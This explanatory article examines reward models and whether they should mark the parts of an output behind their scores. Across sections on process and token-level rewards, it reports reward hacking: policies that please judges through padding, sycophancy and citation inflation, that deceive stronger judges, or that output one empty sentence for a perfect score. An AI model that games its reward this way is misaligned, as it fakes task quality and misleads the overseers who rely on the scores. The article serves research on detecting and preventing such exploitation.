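# Should reward models be required to localize their judgments?

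## Reward models, reward hacking and localized judgments

A reward model is an AI model that scores the output of another AI model. Developers mostly use the scores to train the other model, known as the policy, to produce more of what scores well. They also use them to pick the best of several candidate answers. Reward models are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is trained to predict these preferences and is then used in place of the people who expressed them.

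Most reward models return only a number. Some also mark a part of the output, such as a step in a proof or a patch of an image, as responsible for that number. The argument for requiring developers to build the second kind is that reward models make mistakes, policies learn to exploit them, and a person who sees only a number has little chance of noticing. However, the marked part may be the wrong one, and people may find a mistaken score more persuasive when it comes with a location.

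### From preferences to a score

The usual training data are pairs. A person, or increasingly another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns the picks into scores. It assumes that each response $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

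$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

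Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes how developers build a model that produces such scores. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or piece of a word) and outputs one number. Then they run the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$ through the model and minimize

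$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

If an annotator picks an answer because of its third sentence, the label records the choice but not the sentence that prompted it. Training will then credit any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers, whether that is correctness, length or a confident tone. The reward model also passes the whole response through one internal state before scoring it, so the score doesn't show which parts of the response produced it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly criticizes scalar reward models, which output only a number, for giving no explicit account of why one response beats another.

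A generative judge is a reward model that writes text before it gives its verdict. In the simplest version, developers prompt an ordinary language model to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, explain itself briefly, and print a letter for the winner. Developers can also train the judge. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic loss as $-\log \pi(w=l \mid s)$, where $s$ is the instructions, prompt and both responses, $l$ is the label people gave, and $w$ is the judge's verdict. Newer judges write a rationale before the verdict.

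Training a policy still requires a number, so a written verdict has to be converted into one. A common method has the judge compare each response with a reference response from the same policy, then uses the probability the judge assigns to preferring that response as its reward. Wang and colleagues found that these probabilities often collapse when the judge reasons before giving a verdict, which makes them poor measures of how much better a response is. Their alternative has the judge compare the policy's responses with one another and rewards each response based on its number of wins. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also describes hybrid models that output both a number and a critique that names specific flaws.

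*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative judges as more interpretable, which is true in the sense that they give reasons people can read. But the basic loss above depends only on the verdict, so a judge that picks the right letter for bad reasons is not penalized for them.

### How a policy exploits a score

Once a reward model exists, developers train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximize its score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective as

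$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developers wanted some true quality $r^\star$, but the objective uses the score as a stand-in for it.

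Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing what the scorer was meant to reward. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Wang, Tian and colleagues trace the problem to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, which lets very different outputs receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may tie, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will favor it.

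The typical symptom of reward hacking is that the training score keeps rising while quality on the real task, Lambert writes, eventually falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the effect measurable by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans, so that researchers could track the true score as they optimized against an imitation of that model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with current models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Policies trained against judges without written reasoning showed the same pattern. Policies trained against reasoning judges received high scores from the stronger gold-standard judge, but they did so with outputs that deceived it and other judges.

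Developers can miss such problems in production. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

A policy won't necessarily exploit a flaw in a reward model, because it has to stumble on the flaw first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained small policies against seven judges and saw exploitation in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. A list of a reward model's biases therefore shows what a policy could exploit, but not necessarily what it will exploit.

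### Biases that remained in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. To test for length bias, it had each model compare a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem with a correct one. The correct answer was either of ordinary length (about 171 words on average) or padded (about 477). An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against this preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

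Hedging also affected the models' accuracy, which fell by an average of 22.6% when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer. The test of agreement with users is perhaps the most telling, because it kept only questions that a model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored that answer on 23.7% to 63.3% of those questions. Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the answer options affected scores, and that scores correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. Most of these tests use questions with known answers, so the effects may not be the same size for essays or advice.

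*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines flawed responses in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, mainly law and compliance. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 matched pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For the 784 professional pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model rewrote each answer to plant one specific failure, and law students reviewed the results. The rewritten answers are almost the same length as the originals (an average ratio of 1.01), so a model cannot tell them apart by length.

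Eight scalar reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some did much worse on individual patterns. When the hacked answer dropped appropriate caveats such as "likely" or "generally", one model favored the good answer only 21.4% of the time. On "citation inflation", where the hacked answer adds citations that do not support it, results ranged from 46.3% to 95.5%. Larger models were not always better on that pattern. The best had 1.8 billion parameters, while the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 79.1%. A language model inserted these failures on request, so the benchmark, like the tests of Fein and colleagues, shows where reward models could be hacked but not which of these weaknesses a policy would exploit.

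Both groups also reduced some biases by estimating which direction in a reward model's internal state corresponds to a bias and removing that direction's influence on the score. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases toward length, certainty and position this way, but could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. Liu, Bo and colleagues gained 21.1 percentage points on the patterns they targeted. Both methods work without the reward model marking anything in a response, but they require examples of a bias that somebody has already identified. Marking parts of a response might help people find such biases.

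### What counts as a localized judgment

A localized judgment is a score or verdict that identifies the parts of the output supposedly responsible for it. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while other models score single tokens or regions of an image. *SRUM* (2025), a training method for models that both interpret and generate images, requires the model to rate objects in an image from −1 to 1 and give a written reason, then converts the ratings into a map of rewards. A generative judge can quote the offending phrase in its rationale. Engineers can also compute an attribution for a finished reward model, which assigns each part of the input a share of the score.

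These pointers relate to the score in different ways. The region ratings in *SRUM* are used to compute the reward, so changing a rating changes the reward. A quotation in a rationale is text that the judge wrote near its verdict, and it may have had little effect on the verdict. An attribution is calculated after the score, and its accuracy depends on the method used. Even step scores can be ambiguous. In Lambert's formula for process reward models, a step's score depends on the prompt and every earlier step, so a low score for step six could reflect something in step three.

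### Accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

A good pointer has three properties. Location accuracy is how well it matches the places where people mark real flaws or merits. Faithfulness is how well it identifies what caused the score. Usefulness is whether it helps reviewers make better or quicker decisions. A small example shows why these properties should be treated separately.

Suppose a user asks how altitude affects the boiling point of water. The answer correctly explains that air pressure falls with height, but wrongly concludes that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. It ends with twelve genuine, neatly formatted references, none of them about boiling. A reviewer has to decide whether the answer is correct. People who know some physics mark only the wrong sentence, but the reward model gives the answer a high score. An engineer finds that deleting the references lowers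 the score sharply, while correcting the wrong sentence barely changes it.

If the pointer marks the sentence that contains the error, its location is accurate, but it is unfaithful because that sentence did not produce the score. It may not be useful either, because a highlight beneath a high score looks like praise, and a reviewer who is weak in physics could mistake the sentence for the best part of the answer.

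If the pointer marks the references, it is faithful, because they did produce the score, but it misses the error. The reviewer looks up three references, finds that they exist, and approves the answer.

A pointer to the sentence about air pressure is neither accurate nor faithful, but the reviewer pauses there, remembers that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is low, and catches the mistake in the next line. An experiment that measures correct decisions would count this lucky catch as a success.

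Usefulness also depends on the reviewer's job. For someone looking for reward hacking, the mark on the references is the most useful pointer because it shows what the policy could exploit. So a close match with human marks is not evidence that a pointer explains the score, and a pointer that does explain the score doesn't necessarily help anyone grade an answer. Each property needs its own test. The basic test for faithfulness is to change the marked part and see whether the score moves.

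### The case for a requirement and the case against it

One argument for requiring localized judgments is that they save reading time. A single training run in Lyu and colleagues' experiments produces 76,800 responses, more than anyone will read, even though the policy is tiny by current standards. A reviewer can check a marked passage faster than a whole output, and only has to judge whether that passage deserves what the score implies. Marks could also reveal patterns across many responses. If the marks on high-scoring answers keep landing on reference lists, a developer can discover a bias toward reference lists without having suspected one. Even a bad mark gives the developer something specific to dispute, which a score alone does not.

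The case against requiring localization is that a plausible pointer may hide the real cause of a judgment. A reviewer who sees a genuine error marked has good reason to think the reward model is working, and may stop looking before reaching the references. This can lead to over-reliance, in which people accept an AI's judgment when it is wrong and they would have done better alone. Better pointers might not solve a second problem, which is that some causes can't be located in any passage of the output. Length is a property of the whole response, agreement with a mistaken user depends on the user's message as much as on the answer, and in the pairs where RewardHackBench drops the caveats, the fault is the missing words. A reward model required to mark a passage would have to mark one in these cases too, and that passage would be at best part of the explanation.

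## Scoring each step: process reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so a low score also identifies a particular step. Researchers have mostly built and tested these models on mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which step went wrong. This makes step scores useful for studying how accurately a reward model can locate errors, and what happens to that accuracy once a policy is trained against the scores.

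### How a step gets its score

For a question $q$ and a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the model computes

$$r_i = \mathrm{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i).$$

A process reward model scores each step using only the question and the steps so far. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a simple way to build one in *ProcessBench*. They took a language model trained on mathematics, replaced its next-token prediction layer with one that classifies a step as correct or incorrect, and trained it to classify each step at the line break that follows.

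Where the line breaks fall determines how precisely a step score can locate an error. Some models put a break after every short phrase, while others put several inferences in one paragraph, and a reviewer who sees a low score on a long paragraph still has to search it for the error. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to move the breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning.

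Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. If someone makes a slip but is about to notice it, the first kind of model should give that step a low score. The second kind might not, because the person will probably still succeed. The training labels largely determine which kind of model a developer gets.

### Where the labels come from

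The most direct source of step labels is people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one got the label "correct", and the marked step and every step after it got "incorrect". The 1,560 marked solutions produced 9,856 step labels.

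Annotators usually stop at the first mistake because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution wrongly finds that $x = 2$ and then does valid algebra with that value, people can reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct. Even the first mistake can be hard to agree on. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators, out of up to five, agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, their hardest source, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%.

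Human marking is expensive, so many developers label steps by sampling continuations instead. For example, they stop a solution after step three, have a language model finish it eight times, and count how many attempts reach the known answer. If six do, step three gets a label of 0.75. This requires an answer key but no annotators. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, got its labels this way.

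Zheng and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the method. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not carry over to steps that another model wrote. Models also often reach right answers through wrong steps. Annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A wrong step will get a good label if the continuation repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses this by instructing a language model to read the step with its continuation and label the step incorrect if the continuation had to fix it.

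Other automatic labels change what a low score means. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. They labeled each step by how strongly and steadily the model's routing favored the selected subnetworks, then trained a separate process reward model to predict those labels. Using this reward model to choose which step to redo improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points over the strongest competing process reward model. But a low score from it means that the mixture-of-experts model's routing was unsettled at that step. Deng and colleagues showed that unsettled routing tends to accompany low scores from other process reward models, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human marks.

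Human labels still seem hard to replace for locating errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly at finding the first wrong step, and a model with additional large-scale step supervision performed best overall.

### The early case for supervising steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of supervising steps with supervising answers on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Without a reward model, a policy trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of final answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a policy trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the answer-trained policy's contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained policy's. In one example, the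 answer-trained policy correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues' best system reduced such hidden mistakes to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Surprisingly, it used a reward model trained only on final answers, and a system with a step-supervised reward model did about as well, at 3.8%. The first model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognizing a sound step is easier than computing the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might not hold in other domains, where bad steps are less likely to ruin the result.

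In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and found a clear advantage for step supervision. Their step-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. They also released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels that many later models and benchmarks use.

Uesato and colleagues also argued that supervising steps is safer. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage such steering. People also have to understand a step before they can approve it, which should favor reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues noted that experiments had yet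 to test these arguments, and cautioned that written steps may not represent a model's internal reasoning.

The argument is strongest when a person rates each step. In practice, a learned model does most of the rating, and a policy can learn to produce steps that this model overrates.

### From step scores to one reward

Suppose a solution has four steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. A developer can combine these scores into a single reward in several ways, which give very different results.

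Taking the last score gives a reward of 0.9. This makes sense if the scores estimate the chance of success, because the last estimate takes the whole solution into account. A reviewer who sees all four scores can tell that either the solution seemed to be in trouble at step three and then recovered, or the later scores failed to reflect an error. But the 0.3 at step three did not affect the reward, so pointing to that step as the explanation for the reward is unfaithful, even if the step is wrong.

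Taking the minimum gives 0.3. This suits scores that measure correctness, since one wrong step invalidates a proof. The reviewer can see that step three set the reward. Raising its score would raise the reward up to 0.9, the next-lowest score, and raising any other score would not change the reward. The reviewer still doesn't know which words in step three were responsible, or whether the model was reacting to something earlier.

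Multiplying the scores gives about 0.23. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the entire solution is correct. Without step three, the product would be about 0.77, so a reviewer can see how much that step lowered it. The product alone is harder to interpret, because a long solution can have a low product without containing a bad step. For example, twenty steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.54.

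Adding the scores would be a mistake because extra steps raise the total. Here, a harmless fifth step scoring 0.9 would raise it from 3.05 to 3.95. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy trained on summed step rewards that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. It proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onward.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different fix, which is to reward each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct. These logarithms are never positive, so extra steps can't add reward, and their sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. However, this creates the opposite incentive, to write fewer steps. Under a minimum, a product or a sum of logarithms, each further step can lower the reward but can't raise it, so a policy can protect its reward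 by writing one safe sentence and stopping.

### How often the first wrong step is found

ProcessBench has become a common test of location accuracy. It contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one a model must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ its accuracy on fully correct ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

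A model that approves everything has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so its score is zero. Benchmarks usually report the score multiplied by 100.

In 2024 Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, and Zheng and colleagues' model, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, scored 56.5. General language models did better when asked to check each step. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, scored 87.9. Specialized models have since improved but have not caught up with o1-mini. In November 2026, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues) reported 75.8 for a process reward model with 14 billion parameters.

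Their analysis suggests that the standard design, in which a model scores each step without seeing later ones, is part of the problem. A model working this way located the first error correctly in only 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong step in 37.6%, and missed the error in the rest. Letting the model read the rest of the solution reduced the share of wrong locations to 15.7%, mostly because it stopped penalizing exploratory detours that later steps used. This model also writes an analysis before each label, so developers can supervise its reasons as well as its labels. However, it needs a finished solution, so a search that chooses one step at a time must complete every candidate before scoring it.

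Newer benchmarks are harder. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps. To count as correct, a step had to be properly justified and could not rely on an earlier mistake. A large process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The weaker models mostly failed by marking nearly every step as correct, which is especially unhelpful to a reviewer who relies on the marks to decide where to look.

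GPT-5 scored 89.5 when it only had to say whether a solution contained a mistake, about 20 points higher than when it had to identify the first one. The two tasks used different prompts, so the gap isn't exact. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. The strongest model tested, Gemini-3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of solutions.

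There is less evidence outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logical and scientific reasoning, and records the type of each error and why the step is wrong. On a benchmark of failed AI agent runs, Zhang and colleagues found that their 14-billion-parameter model identified the earliest faulty step 54.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the best method built on GPT-4.1. Stronger models released since most of these tests would probably do better, although the policies they check have also improved.

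### Noticing a fault and locating it

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) more directly measured the gap between noticing an error and locating it. They took 450 PRM800K solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, then had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from what came before. They gave the altered solutions to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini and asked for the number of the faulty step, which they already knew because they had planted the fault.

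The judges reported a fault in 88.4% to 94.2% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 55.8% to 68.0%. When they reported a fault, the step they named was within two steps of the faulty one 76% to 81% of the time. They tended to name a step before the faulty one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. The judges reported faults in 40.4% to 54.9% of the original solutions. Of the three judges, o4-mini was the most accurate at locating faults. At the rates Mittal and Arike measured, if it checked 100 altered solutions and 100 originals, it would flag about 94 of the altered ones and 40 of the originals. About half of those flags, 68, would be on the right step. If only one solution in ten contained a fault, about 15% of the flags would be correct, and a reviewer would have good reason to start ignoring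 them.

When the judges had to decide whether a single step followed from the steps before it, false alarms dropped to between 10.4% and 29.6%, and the judges still caught 82.7% to 94.7% of the planted faults. This suggests that judges may locate faults more accurately by checking steps one at a time than by searching a whole solution.

Missing steps were harder to detect than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle portion of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, while a reference judge that could see the deleted steps gave 2.2. The reference judge was GPT-4.1, not a person, so the size of the error is uncertain, but removing much of the argument barely affected the judges' ratings. The study also covered only mathematical solutions and used one prompt per task, so better prompts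 might close some of these gaps.

### Training against step scores

The solutions in benchmarks like these were not written to fool the scorer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open process reward models under adversarial pressure. For Skywork's models, which estimate the chance of success, the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. For Qwen's, which look for the first error, they used the lowest step score.

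They began by editing solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the style, by rephrasing, lengthening or shortening a solution, or by reordering the text within a step. None of these changed the average score of either 7-billion-parameter model by more than 0.04, which is what a developer would want.

Other edits broke the logic, and the results were less consistent. Changing the numbers in the question while leaving the solution alone lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen's model and 0.45 for Skywork's. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15. Attaching the solution to an unrelated question should have caused a large drop, but the average fell by only 0.32 and 0.20. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's model as the better of the two at catching swapped questions, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Deleting the question lowered the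 score from Qwen's model by just 0.07.

They conclude that process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's model, whose scores changed sharply when numbers were changed. It is safer to say that each model checks only some aspects of a solution, and that these aspects differ between models. The researchers also found that adding token strings chosen to raise the score could make the smallest model rate flawed solutions highly, but this had much less effect on the other two.

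In the most important experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The process reward model's score was the only reward, but they also tracked the accuracy of the policy's answers.

With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to give the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step that would reduce the minimum step score, which alone determines the reward.

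Tiwari and colleagues then tried to find out what the Skywork policy was being rewarded for. They rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the reward had depended on the policy's reasoning, the score should have stayed about the same.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
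| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing but doesn't necessarily reflect good reasoning, since the policy solved almost none of its training problems.

This applies the basic faithfulness test to style. The researchers did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop could come from rephrasing itself. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions in the earlier edits lowered the score of Skywork's larger model by an average of only 0.02. If the smaller model behaves similarly, style had little effect on its scores for ordinary text but a larger effect for text from a policy trained against it. A developer who tested only ordinary solutions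 would have concluded that style was not a problem.

The step scores looked fine, which is worrying for oversight. In the Qwen run, a reward of 1.0 means that no step scored lower than that, so a reviewer who used low step scores to decide what to read would have read these outputs last. The sentence contains no error, so the scores were right not to mark one, but a person reading the text would have seen the problem at a glance. The Skywork policy's solutions take more skill to judge, but anyone who followed the mathematics or had the answer key would have noticed that almost all of them were wrong.

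The policy in this experiment was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. A more capable policy might find honest solutions before it found the exploit. The training runs used only two process reward models, both small by 2026 standards. The runs show that a policy can hack step scores without producing a single suspicious step, but not how often this happens in larger training runs.

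### Adding outcome checks

One reply is that developers can combine step scores with a check on the outcome, as Tiwari and colleagues themselves recommend. In their runs, comparing the reward with the accuracy of the answers would have exposed the problem early, and rewarding correct answers would have left the model nothing to gain from the empty sentence.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar failure in a more realistic setting, and a partial fix. The policy was a video-editing agent whose reward combined a process score for each turn with an outcome score for the finished result. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so the process score rose while the outcome score fell. Including an outcome score did not prevent this failure because the process score still had enough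 weight to lead the policy to stop before finishing.

The researchers then reduced the weight on the process score to zero between the 20th and 30th training updates, leaving only the outcome reward. On three of the four types of task, the result was about the same as training on outcomes throughout (an average of 0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, the policy improved by 0.141 over its untrained version, against 0.050 with outcomes alone. The process score seems to have helped early in training but done harm once the policy had learned to exploit it.

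Outcome checks can't catch flawed solutions that reach the right answer, which made up about half of the correct answers to the hardest problems in ProcessBench. They also need a checkable outcome. More than three quarters of the samples in Hard2Verify are open-ended, with no short answer to compare against a key, and most essays, advice and research also lack one. A developer can have a separate monitor read such outputs for signs of hacking, or have another reward model score the final result, though a policy can learn to exploit that score too.

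## Scoring tokens, spans and image regions

A low step score narrows down where an error is, but a reviewer still has to find it within the step, and essays and images have no obvious steps to score. Some reward models therefore score tokens, spans (runs of consecutive tokens) or image regions instead. Scoring smaller parts requires more precise labels and assumes that the flaw is in a particular place.

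In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made an early case for scoring parts of an answer. Annotators marked errors in long answers and sorted them by type. The researchers trained one reward model to score short segments for problems such as irrelevance and repetition, another to score sentences for factual errors, and a third to score whole answers for completeness. In human evaluations, a policy trained with all three made fewer errors than one trained on preferences between whole answers.

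Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built *TLDR* ("token-level detective reward model"), which scores each token in a description of an image. They planted errors in correct descriptions, so they knew which tokens were wrong without needing people to mark them. Human annotators worked about three times as fast with the model's marks.

### From marked passages to token labels

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark errors in mathematical solutions without dividing the solutions into steps. To get labels, they used four language models as critics, each of which read solutions by GPT-4o-mini and copied out the passages it judged wrong.

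On average, only 64% of the critics' quotations matched the solution word for word, and for the worst critic only 27% did. Another model then looked for the passage each inexact quotation was meant to reproduce, which raised the average to 98%. Generative judges that quote from an output could easily misquote it too, so a developer should check that each quotation appears in the output before showing it to a reviewer.

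Every token that overlaps a quoted passage gets a label of 1, and every other token gets 0. Min and colleagues averaged these labels over repeated critiques and over the four critics, with more weight on critics that agreed better with stronger models. This produces a label $a_t$ between 0 and 1 for each token $t$. The model in training outputs a probability $p_t$ that the token is wrong, and its loss on that token is

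$$\ell_t = -\big[\,w_1\, a_t \log p_t + w_0\,(1-a_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

where $w_1$ is the share of tokens that count as correct and $w_0$ is the share that count as wrong. Without these weights, a model could get a low loss by marking almost nothing, since most tokens are correct. If 5% of the tokens are wrong, each wrong token has a weight of 0.95 and each correct one a weight of 0.05, so the two groups matter equally overall.

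The largest trained model, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 64.6 on solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that were wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the model marked. Three of the four critics that supplied its training labels did worse. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference answers for this test, so the result measures agreement with stronger models. People who reviewed a sample of those answers rated them 4.63 out of 5, however.

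The model was much less accurate on unfamiliar text. Its F1 fell to 41.4 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it scored between 41 and 50 on code by GPT-4o-mini. Training on a wider mix of data raised the scores on that code above 70 but barely helped with Gemini's solutions. This is a particular problem for reward models because a policy's writing changes as it trains, so the marks may become less accurate during a training run.

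### Rewarding and penalizing single tokens

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used token labels directly as a training signal to reduce hallucinations, which here means statements that the supplied documents do not support. On a set of financial questions, these errors averaged only 2.8% of the tokens in a response, but 94.7% of groups of eight responses contained at least one response with an error. Penalizing every token in a response with an error would mostly penalize correct text.

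The evaluator is an ordinary language model with detailed instructions and no training in scoring tokens. It lists the factual claims in a response, checks each one against the documents, and copies the shortest passage that contains each error. If a response states that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, the evaluator should copy "11.4%".

A program then finds the copied passage in the response. It looks for an exact match first and, if there isn't one, ignores differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. It then splits the response into tokens and marks every token that overlaps the passage. When these tokens differ from the ones the policy generated, the program decodes longer and longer portions of the original sequence to work out which characters belong to which token. If the evaluator can't isolate the error, the program marks the whole claim.

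Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive weight and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. For a response with $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the weights are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token.} \end{cases}$$

If a response has 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, so the positive and negative weights sum to zero. The correct words around an error, such as "total revenue declined by", get zero. Every token in a response without errors also gets zero, because otherwise the policy could earn more reward by adding safe facts.

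This balance matters because token rewards can be hacked too. With the balanced weights, 92.5% of responses to the financial questions contained no unsupported claims, and 57.9% made at least as many claims as the untrained model's response. When Li and colleagues removed the positive weights, these figures fell to 78.2% and 36.1%. When they instead gave every supported token a fixed weight of 1, 77.4% of responses made at least as many claims as the untrained model's, but only 49.6% contained no unsupported claims. The model seems to learn to say less when it is only penalized, and to pad its responses when the bonus is fixed.

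Precise marks also helped. When the researchers penalized the whole of each wrong claim, the two figures were 82.4% and 46.8%. Leaving out 20% of the marks on wrong tokens reduced the share of responses without unsupported claims to 87.5%, while falsely marking 20% of supported tokens reduced it to 76.5%. The researchers conclude that false marks are more harmful than missing ones, but the second test probably changed far more marks, because wrong tokens are so rare.

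People checked the evaluator's work on 90 responses. Within the claims it had correctly judged to be wrong, 94.6% of the tokens it marked as errors were errors. But 18.7% of all the claims it judged to be wrong were fine, and a reviewer would see the marks on those as well.

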